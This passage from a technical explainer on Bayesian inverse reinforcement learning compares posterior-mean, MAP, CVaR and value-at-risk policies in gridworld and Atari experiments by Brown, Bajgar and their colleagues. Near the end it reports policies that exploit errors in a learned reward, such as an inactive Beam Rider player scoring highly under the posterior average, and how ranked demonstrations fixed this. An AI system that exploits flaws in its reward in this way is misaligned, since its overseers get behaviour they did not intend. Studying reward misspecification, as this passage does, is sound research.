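In gridworlds a learner can compute optimal policies exactly, which removes this difficulty. Brown and colleagues tested the posterior mean of ordinary Bayesian IRL on 100 random 6-by-6 grids, with four features and rewards drawn from a uniform distribution. The experts were optimal, as in Choi and Kim's experiments, but the likelihood used β = 50, under which serious mistakes are very unlikely. The mean policy's loss was 0.044 after two demonstrations and 0.006 after thirty.

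Brown and colleagues then gave the same learner trajectories of random movement in place of optimal demonstrations. The policy loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.5, no matter how many trajectories the learner received. Under the likelihood with β = 50, each random step counts as a nearly flawless choice, so more data cannot correct the error. These tests did not include the MAP estimate, but they support the view that the posterior mean can work well with optimal experts if the likelihood describes them accurately.

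A learner sometimes does better by assuming a different β from the expert's. Bajgar and colleagues generated demonstrations with four values of β, from almost random to almost optimal, and trained a learner under each of the four assumptions. With little data, the learner predicted the best actions more accurately when it assumed a lower β than the expert's. With more data, the true value mattered more. Overall, they advise underestimating β slightly rather than overestimating it. In the five-state chain, however, a low β makes the posterior mean fail, so the advice may not apply to every problem. Their learner also used an approximate posterior, and a lower β might partly compensate for the approximation.

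### A well-sampled posterior

The main experiment by Bajgar and colleagues is close to a fair test of the posterior mean. They generated 100 random gridworlds of 8 by 8 cells, drew each cell's reward from a Gaussian distribution, and used the same distribution as the learner's prior. A Boltzmann expert with β = 2 provided five demonstrations of at most five steps each, and they gave the learner the value of β. They then drew 5,000 posterior samples with ValueWalk, the MCMC method that works with Q-values. The samples' 90 per cent intervals contained a cell's true reward 89 per cent of the time, so the samples were well calibrated.

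They evaluated each policy by its return under the true reward, its average return over the posterior, and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is its average return over the worst 10 per cent of posterior rewards. On the scale for each gridworld, a random policy's return under the true reward is 0 and the optimal policy's is 100.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% (CVaR) |
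|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the posterior mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Best for CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

The policy that is optimal under the true reward does badly under the posterior because it relies on information the learner lacks. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. The learner has little evidence about the others, and the posterior gives considerable probability to negative rewards there. The optimal policy enters these cells whenever their true rewards make it worthwhile. The mean policy tends to avoid them because entering them is not worthwhile on average over the posterior. It loses about a quarter of the attainable return under the true reward, but it has the highest posterior average, as Theorem 3 implies.

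The posterior average is above 100, the score of the optimal policy, partly because of the scaling, which can have this effect even when the posterior is exactly right. Suppose two rewards are equally probable after the demonstrations and one policy is optimal for both. It earns 5 more than random behaviour under the first reward and 15 more under the second, so its expected gain is 10. The score divides this expected gain by the optimal policy's gain under the true reward, giving 200 if the first reward is true and 67 if the second is, or 133 on average. The policy's score under the true reward is 100 in either case.

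The prior also doesn't quite match how Bajgar and colleagues built the gridworlds. After drawing the rewards, they made the 10 per cent of cells with the highest rewards terminal, meaning the episode ends there. The learner is given the terminal cells but uses the same prior for every cell. It will therefore tend to overestimate the rewards of the remaining cells, where an agent can stay and collect the reward repeatedly, and underestimate those of the terminal cells. This probably explains some of the gap between the mean policy's posterior average of 112.1 and its true score of 75.4.

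Bajgar and colleagues report no MAP policy in their main results or appendices. By Theorem 3, no policy, including the one for the MAP reward, can have a posterior average above 112.1, apart from sampling error. The MAP policy's score under the true reward is harder to predict, because of the mismatch in the prior and because the scaling gives more weight to gridworlds where there is little to gain. Adding a gradient search for the MAP reward to this experiment would give the comparison that Choi and Kim's simulations could not.

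### When the posterior is only approximate

MCMC becomes too slow in large problems. Variational inference is faster and searches a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, for one close to the posterior. The quality of this approximation affects the learner's policy far more than switching from expected return to CVaR does. Bajgar and colleagues compared two variational methods on the same 100 gridworlds and evaluated the resulting policies under the ValueWalk posterior.

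| Method and policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues found that it was overconfident, with 90 per cent intervals that contained the true reward just 52 per cent of the time. The policy for its mean reward did worse than acting at random. Theorem 3 doesn't rule this out, because it only guarantees that the policy is best under AVRIL's own posterior.

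Bajgar and colleagues' own method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), learns a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values. A neural network gives the mean and standard deviation of each Q-value and determines how strongly the values are correlated. Training raises the probability of the demonstrations and penalises distance from the prior over rewards. To compute rewards from Q-values, the method subtracts the discounted value of the next state, which is the maximum of several Gaussian variables. This maximum is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance.

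QVIRL approximates the posterior over rewards with a Gaussian, which peaks at its mean, so its posterior mean and MAP estimate are the same reward. The exact posterior can be skewed. In a 3-by-3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the reward distributions for many cells had a longer tail towards low values. QVIRL roughly matched the means and variances of the ValueWalk samples there, so its single reward is best understood as an approximation to the exact posterior mean.

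The approximation lowers performance under the true reward by about 5 points compared with ValueWalk, but it makes much larger problems feasible. With 20 demonstrations from raw screen images, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single estimate of the Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740.

An ensemble is another substitute for a posterior that requires little computation. The learner trains several networks on the same data, with different starting weights, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Brown and colleagues tried this with five networks trained using T-REX, the method from which they developed Bayesian REX. T-REX learns one reward from ranked demonstrations by maximum likelihood.

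| Game | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,336 | 5,925 |
| Breakout | 221 | 254 |
| Enduro | 587 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,033 | 1,165 |

The ensemble did better in three games and much worse in two. The scores for the single network come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap in scores. If the policy maximised the average of the five rewards, their relative scales would matter too.

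### Policies that use the whole posterior

A learner does not have to reduce the posterior to one reward. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the learner knows the reward of every cell but one. The expert's path avoids this cell, but would have done so whether the cell was good or bad. From another starting point, the shortest path to the goal goes through it. Under the posterior mean, the shortest path is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the learner goes through the unknown cell. If each reward is instead valued at its mean minus two standard deviations, the shortest path is worth 2.7 and the learner takes the detour.

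CVaR expresses the same caution without treating each cell separately. In the earlier example, the walker values only the park (with probability 0.4), the bakery (0.3) or the bookshop (0.3), and the observer chooses between the park route and the high street, which has both shops. Each route has a reward of 0 in more than 10 per cent of cases, so each has a CVaR of 0. If the observer tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected reward is 0.5 whichever place the walker values, so the CVaR is also 0.5. However, the average reward is then lower than the 0.6 expected from always taking the high street.

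The observer would never choose the coin toss by planning with either the mean or the MAP reward, because each makes one route strictly better. But if the observer gave the park a weight of 0.5 and each shop 0.25, the two routes would tie under the weighted mean reward, and the coin toss would be one of the optimal policies. In general, if the learner may randomise, the policy with the highest CVaR at the 10 per cent level is optimal for some pessimistic average of the rewards, in which no reward's weight is more than ten times its posterior probability. However, if policies tie under that average, the average alone does not determine how the learner should mix them.

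In the 8 by 8 gridworlds, caution made little difference when the posterior was good. With ValueWalk, the CVaR policy gained 2.2 points in the worst 10 per cent of cases and lost 4.4 points of posterior average, and the two policies did equally well under the true reward. With QVIRL, the CVaR policy gained only 0.7 points in the worst cases and lost 16.8 points of posterior average. With AVRIL, the cautious policy did better on every measure, although Bajgar and colleagues write that optimising CVaR lowers the mean return for all methods. When a posterior is badly wrong, avoiding what looks risky under it can help even on average.

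Brown and colleagues cite several earlier papers that plan for a distribution of rewards, including *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), but note that those methods have to solve MDPs repeatedly. They instead use the posterior to check finished policies. They compute each policy's average return and its 5 per cent value at risk, which is the return it exceeds under 95 per cent of the sampled rewards.

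This check can expose a policy that exploits errors in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing scores no points, yet its average return under the posterior was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a reasonably good player. A learner that used only the average would have preferred the player that does nothing. But that player's value at risk was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the good player, so a cautious learner would have rejected it.

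The check failed in other games. In Seaquest, the inactive player had a higher average and a higher value at risk than any of the four partly trained players. In Breakout, the MAP policy scored 401 but had a value at risk of −370, compared with 1 for the player who never released the ball. Using value at risk protects a learner only from possibilities that have enough weight in the posterior, and none of the original demonstrations showed a player doing nothing.

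Adding ranked demonstrations solved both problems. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one low-ranked demonstration of inactivity, and the inactive player's average return fell from 2,472 to −322. In Breakout, they added one game played by the MAP policy and one by the inactive player, both correctly ranked. The MAP policy's value at risk then rose to 289, and the inactive player's fell to −13.5.
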